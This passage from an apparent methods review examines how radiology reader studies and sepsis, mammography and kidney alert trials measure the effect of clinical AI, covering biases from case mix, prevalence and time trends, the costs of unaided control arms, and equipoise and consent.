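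Reports took 119 seconds with a draft and 147 without one. Five experts rated the quality of the assisted reports slightly higher on average (4.37 against 4.11 out of 5). When they had to pick the better of the two reports, a majority of the experts chose the assisted one for 52.7% of patients, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The radiologists reported pneumonia in 55.2% of patients with AI drafts and 36.4% without, or about 56 more patients out of 297. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts made junior radiologists more confident, so they reported "possible" findings as definite. But they don't check these diagnoses against an independent standard, so the extra ones could be real cases that radiologists would have missed without the drafts, or false alarms caused by the drafts.

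Each group had only three radiologists, so part of the difference may also come from who was in each group. The paper's p-values are calculated as if the reports were independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Why reader studies and trials can disagree

The trials look more favourable to AI than many of the reader studies. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, for example, readers did much worse with AI on cancers the AI had missed, while sensitivity in MASAI was higher with AI. Both results could be true, because a trial measures the combined effect of good and bad advice at the rates real patients receive them, whereas many reader studies include far more AI errors than a clinic would see.

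Suppose AI raises readers' sensitivity by 12 points on cancers that it flags and lowers it by 32 points on cancers that it misses. If the AI misses a quarter of the cancers, the net effect is 0.75 × 12 − 0.25 × 32 = +1 point. If researchers choose cases so that the AI misses half of the cancers, the net effect is 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 32 = −10 points. A high rate of AI errors, whether researchers plant them or select cases that contain them, therefore makes the overall effect of AI look worse than it would be in practice.

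But it may reduce the harm from each error, because a mistake probably does less damage when readers have already learned to be wary. This depends on their noticing the errors, which some readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study didn't seem to do.

**Cancer-rich case sets.** Fewer than 1% of women at a screening have breast cancer, but reader studies often use sets in which half do, because otherwise each reader would have to read thousands of cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial*, show how much this difference in prevalence could matter. They had three radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms in pairs, half of the mammograms from women with cancer, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's Insight MMG. The AI's errors were real rather than simulated. The researchers also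 had the original radiologists' decisions from routine screening.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, without AI | 61% | 98% |
| Reader study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Reader study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The three radiologists were not told how many cancers the set contained. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that they gradually realised there were many and became more willing to recall patients. The original readers were different people who could see symptoms and biopsy history, so comparing the two groups isn't a clean test of that explanation, but the gap between them is very large.

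The AI's cut-off had been set for ordinary screening, where few women have cancer, and seeing its output moved the radiologists back towards that cut-off. They changed a negative reading to positive only 6 times but changed a positive reading to negative 168 times, and about a third of the women in those 168 cases had cancer. After the consensus discussion, the radiologists using AI found 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found without it.

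In the reader study, AI lowered sensitivity and raised specificity, whereas in MASAI sensitivity was higher with AI and specificity didn't change. A cancer-rich set could explain this difference by making unaided readers too suspicious, which would raise their sensitivity and lower their specificity before AI is added. In real screening, specificity is already above 98% and can hardly improve. Cancer-rich sets therefore tend to exaggerate both the cancers missed because of AI and the false alarms it prevents, at least when the AI has a cut-off meant for screening. The radiologists in the reader study also always read without AI first, so a general change in caution between sessions may have added to the effect.

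**The laboratory effect.** Radiologists may read less well when no patient depends on them. Gur and colleagues (2008) asked nine radiologists to reread, in a laboratory, mammograms they had read in the clinic years before. As a group, they had done better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another. If unaided readers underperform in a study, AI has more mistakes to correct than it would in practice, so its benefit will look too large. Tired or bored readers may also accept wrong advice that they would check if a patient depended on them, which would exaggerate the harm. The size of the effect probably varies. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants disagreed with the specialists about as often as the doctors who had originally diagnosed the patients did.

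The software can underperform outside the laboratory too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a test of Google's mammography AI on 9,266 live cases at 12 British sites, in which the AI did not influence care. The live images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the system's cut-off. A reader study with well-calibrated output would overestimate the benefit to a hospital that did not reset the cut-off.

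**Repeated exposure.** Most participants in reader studies use an AI for a few hours, but the MASAI radiologists used one for 20 months. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher across the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the system and came to trust it as they heard which recalled women had cancer. Subtracting the earlier counts from the final ones gives about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without it among the women screened later, an increase of 57%. This later group had few cancers, so the difference between 20% and 57% could be chance (p ≈ 0.16).

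If trust does grow, short studies will underestimate the effect of both correct and incorrect advice. A radiologist also learns within weeks whether a woman she recalled had cancer, but she may wait up to two years to hear about one she cleared, if she ever does. She could therefore learn quickly that the AI's warnings are useful and only slowly that its low scores are sometimes wrong. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead to over-reliance over time.

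**Legal liability.** In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked US adults to act as jurors judging a fictional radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. For the brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 73% did when an AI had detected the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. For the cancer, the figures were 65% and 79%. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, participants sided with the patient about as often as when there was no AI.

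These findings describe the opinions of mock jurors and don't show how radiologists behave. But a radiologist who expects such a jury has a reason to act on the AI's warnings that she doesn't have in a reader study. She would then find more of the cancers that the AI flags and raise more false alarms when its warnings are wrong. She has little legal reason to follow the AI when it calls an image normal, so liability shouldn't increase the number of cancers that readers miss because of AI. The legal pressure also varies by country. Patients in Sweden can receive compensation without proving that a doctor was negligent, which may have made it easier for the MASAI radiologists to clear most of the women in the AI's highest risk group.

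## What happens when sepsis alerts are shown for some patients and hidden for others?

Doctors can treat a worsening infection only once, so sepsis researchers can't test the same case with and without AI, as radiology researchers can with an X-ray. Instead, they compare patients whose clinicians see an alert with similar patients whose alert stays hidden. In the largest of these trials, patients with visible alerts were about twice as likely to get fluids soon afterwards. They also seemed less likely to die, but only after a statistical adjustment. Smaller trials of individual patients have had mixed results.

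### Giving every patient an alert time

Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls and her breathing quickens at 2 pm. A visible alert appears, and she gets antibiotics at 3 pm. To find out whether the alert sped up her treatment, researchers need to know how long a similar patient would have waited without it. But on a ward with no alert software, nobody records 2 pm as the time to measure from. Researchers could measure from when a doctor first notes a suspicion of sepsis, but this leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody suspected, the ones an alert is meant to help.

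A masked alert solves this problem because the software records its time, even though the treating team never sees the alert. A control patient with the same readings also has an alert recorded at 2 pm. If her antibiotics start at 9 pm, she waited seven hours, compared with one hour for the other patient. The shift is the average difference between treatment after visible alerts and treatment after masked ones.

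This comparison is fair only if showing alerts doesn't change which patients trigger them. In a reader study, the AI's output for an image is fixed. On a ward, the software depends on readings that staff record, and nurses who see alerts may start to measure or record those readings differently. Researchers can avoid this by randomising each patient when the alert fires. But the same nurses then see alerts for some patients and not for others, and the alerts they see may affect how they treat patients whose alerts are hidden. Randomising whole wards reduces this second problem.

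### The SCREEN trial

The SCREEN trial ran in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports its results for 60,055 patients.

The alert used a simple rule called qSOFA, not machine learning. A patient scores one point for a systolic blood pressure of 100 mmHg or less, one for taking 22 or more breaths a minute, and one for reduced alertness. Two points within 12 hours trigger the alert. The false alerts in the trial were real errors made by this rule, since bleeding or a drug reaction could also produce these signs. When planning the trial, Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2021) assumed that only half of the patients with an alert would have sepsis (*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial of Electronic Early*). According to the review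 *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, qSOFA was not designed for screening and detects sepsis less reliably than an older set of criteria.

In *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), a visible alert prompted the bedside nurse to notify the medical team and sent a notification to a handheld device carried by the nurse in charge of the ward. A doctor who opened the patient's file saw a question about whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. Answering "yes" switched the alert off for 24 hours, and "no" for 12. Wards with visible alerts also received training, and their managers got a report every two weeks on how quickly staff were responding. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the alert, training and feedback.

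SCREEN was a stepped-wedge trial. All 45 wards started with masked alerts. About every two months, five more wards switched to visible alerts, in random order, until every ward had them. The researchers excluded two wards after randomisation, leaving 43.

Alerts fired for 4,299 patients in the visible group (14.6%) and 5,394 in the masked group (17.6%). The appraisal service Critical Care Reviews gives these figures for their treatment:

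| Care received | Visible alert | Masked alert |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate blood test within 12 hours of the alert | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours of the alert | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood cultures at any time on the ward | 60.3% | 49.9% |
| New antibiotics at any time on the ward | 80.8% | 72.2% |

The first two rows measure care from the time of the alert, so they show most directly how staff responded. After adjustment, patients with a visible alert were 2.17 times as likely to have fluids ordered (95% confidence interval 1.92 to 2.46) and 1.30 times as likely to have their lactate tested (1.16 to 1.45). The other two rows cover the whole ward stay, so they may include care that began before the alert.

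Visible alerts changed care for only a minority of patients. About 86% got no fluids in the next 12 hours, although some may not have needed them. Seeing an alert may have a somewhat larger effect than the table shows, because some patients in the masked group also had visible alerts. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 12% of patients in the masked group, compared with 73% in the visible group. Patients in the masked group probably had visible alerts mainly because they moved to a ward that had already switched to showing them, and the analysis still counted them in the group of their first ward.

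### Did the alerts save lives?

The main outcome was death in hospital within 90 days. Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals. The adjusted ratios are relative risks for deaths and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and odds ratios for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Visible (29,442 patients) | Masked (30,613 patients) | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
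| Vasopressors | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |
| "Code blue" emergency call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |

The share of patients who died was almost the same in both groups, but the adjusted risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* criticises the trial partly for this reason. But a stepped-wedge trial needs some adjustment, because most masked patients come from the early months and most visible ones from the later months. In SCREEN, the pandemic fell in between, and COVID-19 was diagnosed at admission in 11.8% of the visible group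 and 5.2% of the masked group.

An invented example shows how equal death rates can hide a benefit:

| Alerts | Death rate in early months | Death rate in late months | Death rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 2.9% (80% of the group) | 4.0% (20% of the group) | 3.1% |
| Visible | 2.5% (20% of the group) | 3.4% (80% of the group) | 3.2% |

In both periods, visible alerts reduce the death rate by about 15%. This reduction doesn't show in the overall rates because most patients with visible alerts arrived in the period with the higher death rate.

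If the final analysis followed the published plan, its adjustment may not have fully removed a trend that affected all the wards. The planned model includes terms for the hospital and for whether a ward was taking COVID-19 patients, but it handles time through random effects for wards and periods, not a separate fixed effect for each period. For example, if death rates outside the COVID-19 wards were falling for other reasons, some of that fall could have appeared in the results as an effect of the alerts.

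The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The trial's adjusted estimate is one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, or about 5 per 1,000. Of those 1,000, about 146 would have an alert, and based on the difference in the treatment table, about 11 more of them would get early fluids. Fluids for 11 people can't plausibly prevent five deaths, but earlier antibiotics, closer monitoring or better communication between nurses and doctors may have helped too, and the training could have benefited patients who never had an alert. An imperfect adjustment for time could also explain part of the estimate.

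A Sensible Medicine essay calculates that 1,000 patients would need screening to prevent one death, based on the unadjusted difference of 0.1 percentage points. That difference favours the masked group, so it can't support an estimate of lives saved. The essay's objection to counting only deaths in hospital is stronger, because a patient who went home and died within the 90 days counted as a survivor.

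The other outcomes were mixed. Fewer patients needed vasopressors, but more had emergency calls, kidney treatment and *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. The increase in *C. difficile* fits the greater use of antibiotics. The increase in emergency calls is harder to interpret, and the trade summary *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* notes that it may not mean more patients had cardiac arrests.

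SCREEN therefore gives good evidence that visible alerts changed treatment and weaker evidence that they saved lives.

### Trials that randomised individual patients

Patient-level trials avoid bias from changes over time because both groups are treated in the same months. However, these trials have been much smaller, and their control groups differ from one trial to another.

A 2017 trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues tested a machine-learning system that monitored patients for severe sepsis in two US intensive care units. When the system raised an alert, the charge nurse received a phone call. According to the review *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, 9.0% of the 67 patients in the experimental group died in hospital, compared with 21.3% of the 75 controls. The average hospital stay was 10.3 days in the experimental group and 13.0 days in the control group.

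These percentages correspond to 6 and 16 deaths. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 24 percentage points, and one more death in the machine-learning group would have made the interval include zero. The trial also had no group without alerts. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* that the hospital's existing rule-based detector monitored the control patients. The trial therefore estimated what machine learning added to an older alert.

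Such a large benefit is surprising in intensive care, where staff already watch patients closely. Two earlier trials of rule-based alerts in intensive care, each with more than 400 patients, found no difference in deaths. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care for the management* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis, also found weaker evidence of benefit in intensive care (relative risk of death 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.11) than on ordinary wards (0.71, 0.61 to 0.82).

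Downing and colleagues (2019) tested a rule-based alert for severe sepsis in a randomised trial of 1,123 patients on ordinary wards at a US teaching hospital. Within three hours of the alert, doctors had ordered new antibiotics for 35% of patients whose alert was visible and 37% of those whose alert was hidden (p = 0.53). Deaths and transfers to intensive care didn't differ significantly either. The results may differ from SCREEN's because SCREEN's wards received feedback and training, but the two trials also used different alerts, took place in different hospitals and measured different treatments.

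Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis*, found that patients in a US emergency department got antibiotics sooner when clinicians could see the sepsis flag. Patients entered the trial when a prediction model flagged them, and the flag was visible for 285 and hidden for 313. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the visible flag and 3.0 hours with the hidden one (p = 0.039). Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports that a combined measure of survival and time out of hospital was also better with the visible flag (a median of 24.1 days against 22.5, p = 0.011), but that neither deaths (p = 0.086) nor length of stay (p = 0.124) differed significantly on their own.

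The visible flag also went to a pharmacist, who could help get the antibiotics to the patient. This may be why the flag sped up treatment and Downing's alert didn't, but the trial can't separate the pharmacist's effect from the flag's. The system was a logistic regression model, which learns the weight of each input from past patients, although Zhang and colleagues class it as rule-based.

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (Scott and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent trial of machine-learning alerts in four US children's emergency departments. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which one department switched from silent to visible alerts every ten weeks. The system flagged children who were at high risk of septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by sepsis, but didn't yet have it. Among children with suspected sepsis, 39.0% of the visible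 group and 38.9% of the silent group received antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of sepsis being suspected. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.88), so the trial doesn't rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

This trial also shows why the choice of starting point matters. It had equal numbers of ten-week periods with visible and silent alerts, but the analysis included 979 children from the visible periods and only 352 from the silent ones. Differences in department size or season may explain this. But the alerts could also have made clinicians suspect sepsis in children they would otherwise not have worried about. In that case, the two groups would not be comparable, and measuring time from suspicion would leave out any time saved by suspecting sepsis earlier.

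### Studies without randomisation

Two studies often cited as evidence that sepsis alerts save lives did not randomise patients. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a machine-learning system, in five US hospitals where every alert was visible. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. But clinicians may respond sooner when a patient has clear symptoms or the ward is quiet, and either could improve survival without the alert. Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared deaths from sepsis before and after two emergency departments introduced COMPOSER, another machine-learning system. Afterwards, the death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than a model based on the earlier months predicted. Other changes in care, or in which patients were diagnosed with sepsis,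 could have contributed.

Alerts can lower the recorded death rate from sepsis without saving anyone if they lead doctors to diagnose more mild cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis, and 20 die. Another 100 have mild sepsis that nobody records, and 4 of them die. If alerts led doctors to diagnose all 200 and the same number died, the recorded death rate would fall from 20% to 12%. SCREEN avoided this problem in its main analysis by counting every eligible ward patient, with or without a sepsis diagnosis.

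Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis is consistent with such biases. Alerts reduced the risk of death by 31% in non-randomised studies (relative risk 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.80), but by only 15% in six randomised trials (0.85, 0.61 to 1.17). The trials' interval includes 0.69, so they may have been too small to detect the same benefit. Reductions were larger with machine-learning alerts than with rule-based ones, but only four studies used machine learning, and three of them weren't randomised.

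### Why it is hard to say whether an alert was right

In the radiology experiments, researchers could split the cases by whether the AI was right, because showing its output didn't change the correct answer, but showing a sepsis alert can change it.

Sepsis also develops gradually, as an infection damages organs, so researchers have to choose the point at which it begins. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, reviewed 22 studies and found that the studies measured time from different points, including arrival, the first set of vital signs, the alert itself and when someone recognised sepsis. The same alert could therefore be early by one definition and late by another.

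An alert can also prevent the sepsis that would have confirmed it. Two similar patients might both trigger an alert at 2 pm. The first patient's alert is visible, and she gets antibiotics at 3 pm. Her blood pressure recovers and her organs keep working. She never meets the definition of sepsis, so the researchers score her alert as false. The second patient's alert is hidden. She gets antibiotics at 9 pm, and her kidneys begin to fail at midnight. The researchers score her alert as correct, although the software did equally well for both patients and only the first alert helped.

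This can reverse the apparent effect of correct alerts. In the invented example below, only patients who develop sepsis die.

| | Masked alerts | Visible alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 100 | 100 |
| Would develop sepsis without prompt treatment | 40 | 40 |
| Avoid sepsis because of prompt treatment | 0 | 15 |
| Alerts scored as correct | 40 | 25 |
| Deaths | 10 | 8 |
| Death rate when the alert is scored as correct | 25% | 32% |

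Visible alerts prevent two deaths, but the death rate among patients whose alert is scored as correct rises from 25% to 32%. This happens because prompt treatment moves 15 of the less severe cases out of this group, leaving the sicker patients. The alerts also appear less accurate, with 25% scored as correct instead of 40%.

Researchers can measure accuracy more fairly by looking only at patients whose alerts are masked. Sjövall and Persson (2022), in *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients using a machine learning*, designed a trial of 305 patients partly for this purpose. Their algorithm made predictions for everyone, but they hid the control group's predictions so that these couldn't affect the outcome. The measured accuracy still depends on ordinary care, because doctors who spot an infection without the alert may also prevent sepsis.

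Accuracy in the masked group still doesn't show which of the visible alerts were correct. Researchers could use the masked group to estimate how likely an alert is to be correct, given what was known when it fired, and then compare visible and masked alerts among patients with similar estimates. This would show whether alerts help more when they are more likely to be correct, which is close to the effect of showing correct alerts but not the same.

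Some models can also look accurate but have little effect on treatment because they react to treatment that has already begun. The model in Tarabichi and colleagues' trial used doctors' orders as one of its inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures, the order may raise the patient's score enough to trigger an alert. That alert may well be correct, but the doctor already suspects sepsis. Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested a widely used commercial model, the Epic Sepsis Model, on past patients. Its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but it did no better than chance when the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had recognised the problem.

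Missed cases are even harder to study. If the software fails to detect sepsis, there is no alert to show or hide and no alert time to count from. Staff on wards with visible alerts might still be falsely reassured when no alert appears, much as the mammogram readers may have been by a missing mark. To measure this, researchers would have to find the sepsis cases among patients who never triggered an alert, using some other method, and compare them between the two kinds of ward.

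### Written and simulated cases

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by testing doctors on descriptions of patients rather than on real patients, much as radiology reader studies use old images.

Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 of 24 cases, divided among four conditions: the case alone, the case with doses other doctors had prescribed, the case with doses suggested by an AI, and the case with the AI's suggestion and a simple explanation of which patient details had influenced it. The AI's suggestions significantly changed the doses doctors chose, while the other doctors' prescriptions didn't. Adding the explanation made no clear difference, and how useful doctors found the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations influenced them.

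This experiment measured how much doses changed, which gives more detail than whether a patient received any fluid. It didn't measure whether the new doses were better. Experts disagree about the right amount of fluid for many patients with sepsis, so there is often no firm standard for judging a dose.

Researchers can also give doctors dangerous advice in a simulation, which they couldn't do with real patients. In a 2024 study by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 19 intensive care doctors prescribed treatment in a hospital simulation suite before and after seeing AI recommendations, some of which were deliberately unsafe. Eye-tracking showed that the doctors looked more at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, but didn't look noticeably more at the AI's explanations for them. In a related simulation with 38 doctors, most rejected the unsafe advice. The researchers had made it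 clearly dangerous, so doctors might be less likely to catch a subtler error.

Experiments with written cases can estimate how advice changes doctors' decisions, but not how often busy doctors would miss or ignore a sepsis alert, because the experiment directs their attention to the patient. In SCREEN, doctors acknowledged alerts for only 72% of the patients whose alerts were visible.

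## What does it cost to withhold AI from patients in a trial?

Some patients in the unaided arm of a trial may miss a benefit that the AI would have brought. The arm can also cost the hospital money and take up staff time. But if every patient gets the AI, researchers have no comparison group and can't find out whether it helps.

### What control patients may have missed

Data from MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography screening, are detailed enough to estimate what the control group missed by being screened without AI. Gommers and colleagues found 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without it, or about 11 fewer for a group the size of the control group (52,872 women). Hernström and colleagues reported that screening found 262 cancers in the control group. At the AI group's detection rate, calculated from their counts, it would have found about 337, or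 75 more.

The ranges below apply the published 95% confidence intervals to the control group's counts, so they are approximate.

| Control group | Actual | Expected with AI | Difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 | 11 fewer | 33 fewer to 17 more |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 337 | 75 more | 24 to 134 more |

The 11 interval cancers may not reflect a real harm from withholding AI, because the trial showed only that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, and the range includes the possibility that the control women were better off. The women who received AI also took a risk, because the trial's 20% non-inferiority margin allowed up to about 19 extra interval cancers in their group.

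The estimate of 75 cancers is firmer, but most of them would probably still be diagnosed. About 11 may have surfaced as interval cancers, and most of the others would probably be found at the next screening, 18 months to two years later, or at a later one. Some might never have caused symptoms. The harm to each woman depends on how far her cancer progressed in the meantime. Delay probably matters most for fast-growing types such as triple-negative cancer, which lacks the three receptors that several breast cancer drugs act on. Screening found 16 of these with AI and 6 without it.

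Finding a cancer earlier can also lengthen survival after diagnosis without lengthening life. Suppose a woman's cancer would cause symptoms at 62 and kill her at 66. If screening finds it at 60 but treatment works no better, she survives six years after diagnosis instead of four and still dies at 66. To estimate how many deaths, if any, resulted from finding the 75 cancers later, we would need to know how much the delay raised each woman's risk of dying. If it raised the risk by 3 percentage points for 50 of the women and not at all for the rest, we would expect 1.5 additional deaths. If it didn't raise anyone's risk, we would expect none. MASAI didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, so we can't tell from it which estimate is closer.

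All these losses are measured against giving AI to everyone from April 2021, before anyone had the results. Without the trial, women in the region would have had the same double reading as the control group.

### Money and staff time

Radiologists made 48,444 more readings in MASAI's control group than in its AI group. Eleven of the 16 radiologists normally read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year. At 5,000 readings each, the extra readings would take almost ten radiologists a year. However, Hernström and colleagues note that the value of the time saved depends on how much the hospital pays for the software.

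Withholding alerts can save clinicians time, because each visible alert takes a little attention away from something else. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up warning that a patient's kidneys were suddenly failing. The software generated 226,316 alerts for 6,030 patients, including silent alerts recorded for the control group. A visible alert appeared each time a doctor or other prescriber opened the patient's file, until that person responded to it.

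### What nobody learns without an unaided group

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, after promising studies on test sets. Medicare (the US public insurer for older people) and many private insurers began to pay for it. Many clinics hadn't adopted CAD, so researchers could still check whether it worked in practice.

Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002. During that time, seven of the facilities began using R2 ImageChecker, which made real errors.

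| Seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 0.32 |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | <0.001 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | <0.001 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 0.90 |

With CAD, radiologists sent more healthy women for tests and found about as many cancers as before. Only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with CAD, too few to rule out a real gain in sensitivity. The evidence for a drop in specificity is stronger. Specificity was 89.2% at the 36 facilities that never used CAD. The seven that adopted it were above that figure beforehand and below it afterwards, so a lasting difference between the two groups can't explain the change.

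Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015) repeated the comparison for digital mammography in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Radiologists read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*. Sensitivity, specificity and the detection of invasive cancer didn't differ, but radiologists using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) described CAD as raising costs without benefiting patients.

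Neither study randomised anyone, so differences between clinics may have affected the results. Only a fifth of the mammograms in Lehman's sample were read without CAD, but if those had been read with it too, researchers could have compared CAD's results only with those from earlier years, when equipment and patients may have differed.

### Does a promising system end the uncertainty?

The usual defence of an unaided arm relies on equipoise, real uncertainty among experts about which arm is better for patients. It has four premises:

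1. Doctors owe each patient care that experts have no good reason to think worse than an available alternative.
2. Random assignment respects this duty if experts are uncertain which arm is better.
3. Experts are uncertain whether patients do better with this AI system than without it.
4. A trial with an unaided arm can reduce that uncertainty, and a less costly study can't.

If all four are true, researchers may leave the AI out of some patients' care. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that the uncertainty has to exist in the expert community as a whole. On his view, a radiologist who personally believes in the AI can still take part in the trial.

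One could argue that a trial doesn't need equipoise, because people may choose to accept a small expected loss to help future patients. This argument works for volunteers who understand the choice, but it is a weaker defence of trials like MASAI and Wilson's, which didn't ask each patient for consent.

Most disagreement is about the third premise. Critics argue that if a regulator has approved a system and readers do better with it in experiments, experts already have good reason to think that unaided care is worse. CAD is a counterexample, since it had regulatory approval and promising experimental results. The kidney alert also looked like an obvious improvement, because doctors record fewer than half of hospital cases of acute kidney injury.

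Wilson's alert used a fixed rule, not machine learning, to detect rising creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. From March 2018 to December 2019, software at six US hospitals randomly assigned each patient a visible or a silent alert. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with visible alerts got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those with silent alerts (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The death rate was 8.9% in both groups, but it differed between types of hospital.

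| Deaths within 14 days | Visible alert | Silent alert | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74–1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22–2.72) |

At the non-teaching hospitals, about 27 more patients with visible alerts died than would have died at the silent group's rate. The silent group's rate matched those hospitals' death rate in the two years before the study, so it wasn't unusually low. But the researchers split the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, and adjusting for patients' characteristics reduced the relative risk to 1.58. They also couldn't find a cause, since extra fluids, drugs and specialist consultations didn't explain the deaths.

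Wilson and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating", which seems right. They also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", but a subgroup result can't establish that. The trial can be defended without proof of harm, as long as nobody could have known beforehand that the alert was safe and useful.

Kidney alerts have looked more beneficial in studies without randomisation. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten such studies, seven of which reported better outcomes, while the three earlier randomised trials found less benefit and some signs of harm. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with a total of 41,837 patients. They found that alerts did not reduce deaths but that kidney injury worsened less, so the alerts may still do some good.

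The poor results of past tools can't justify withholding every new one indefinitely. After MASAI, it is hard to claim that experts are still uncertain whether Swedish radiologists find more cancers with the AI system it tested. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* treats the trial as confirming that AI-supported reading has a role in future screening. Experts can still reasonably be uncertain about the system's effect on deaths from breast cancer, or about other AI systems and countries.

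Software updates can bring some uncertainty back. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on old Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to no more of the interval cancers, which they had missed (44.5% against 45.0%). A trial could compare the two versions in practice without withholding AI from any patient.

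### Consent

Women were told about the MASAI trial in their invitation letters and text reminders, and they could opt out when they came for screening. Hardly anyone did, which might mean that women approved of the trial or that few read the details. Those who opted out received standard reading without AI, as the control group did, so women in the control group didn't lose access to AI by taking part.

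Wilson's patients couldn't opt out in this way. In *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (The BMJ, 2021), Wilson explains that an ethics committee can waive consent if a study respects patients' rights and welfare, would be unworkable with consent, and poses no more than minimal risk. Asking control patients for consent would have revealed their kidney injury to them, and they would have mentioned it to their doctors. The risk seemed minimal because the alert only repeated information already in the file and suggested simple steps such as a urine test.

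This waiver is in tension with the trial's purpose. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 24.5% to 19.6% in the share of patients who got worse, needed dialysis or died. If an alert might spare about 5 patients in 100 these outcomes, withholding it doesn't sound like a minimal risk. The best defense of the waiver is that patients with silent alerts received the care they would have had without the trial. But this defense holds only while the alert isn't part of normal care, and it doesn't cover patients with visible alerts, because the trial did change their care.

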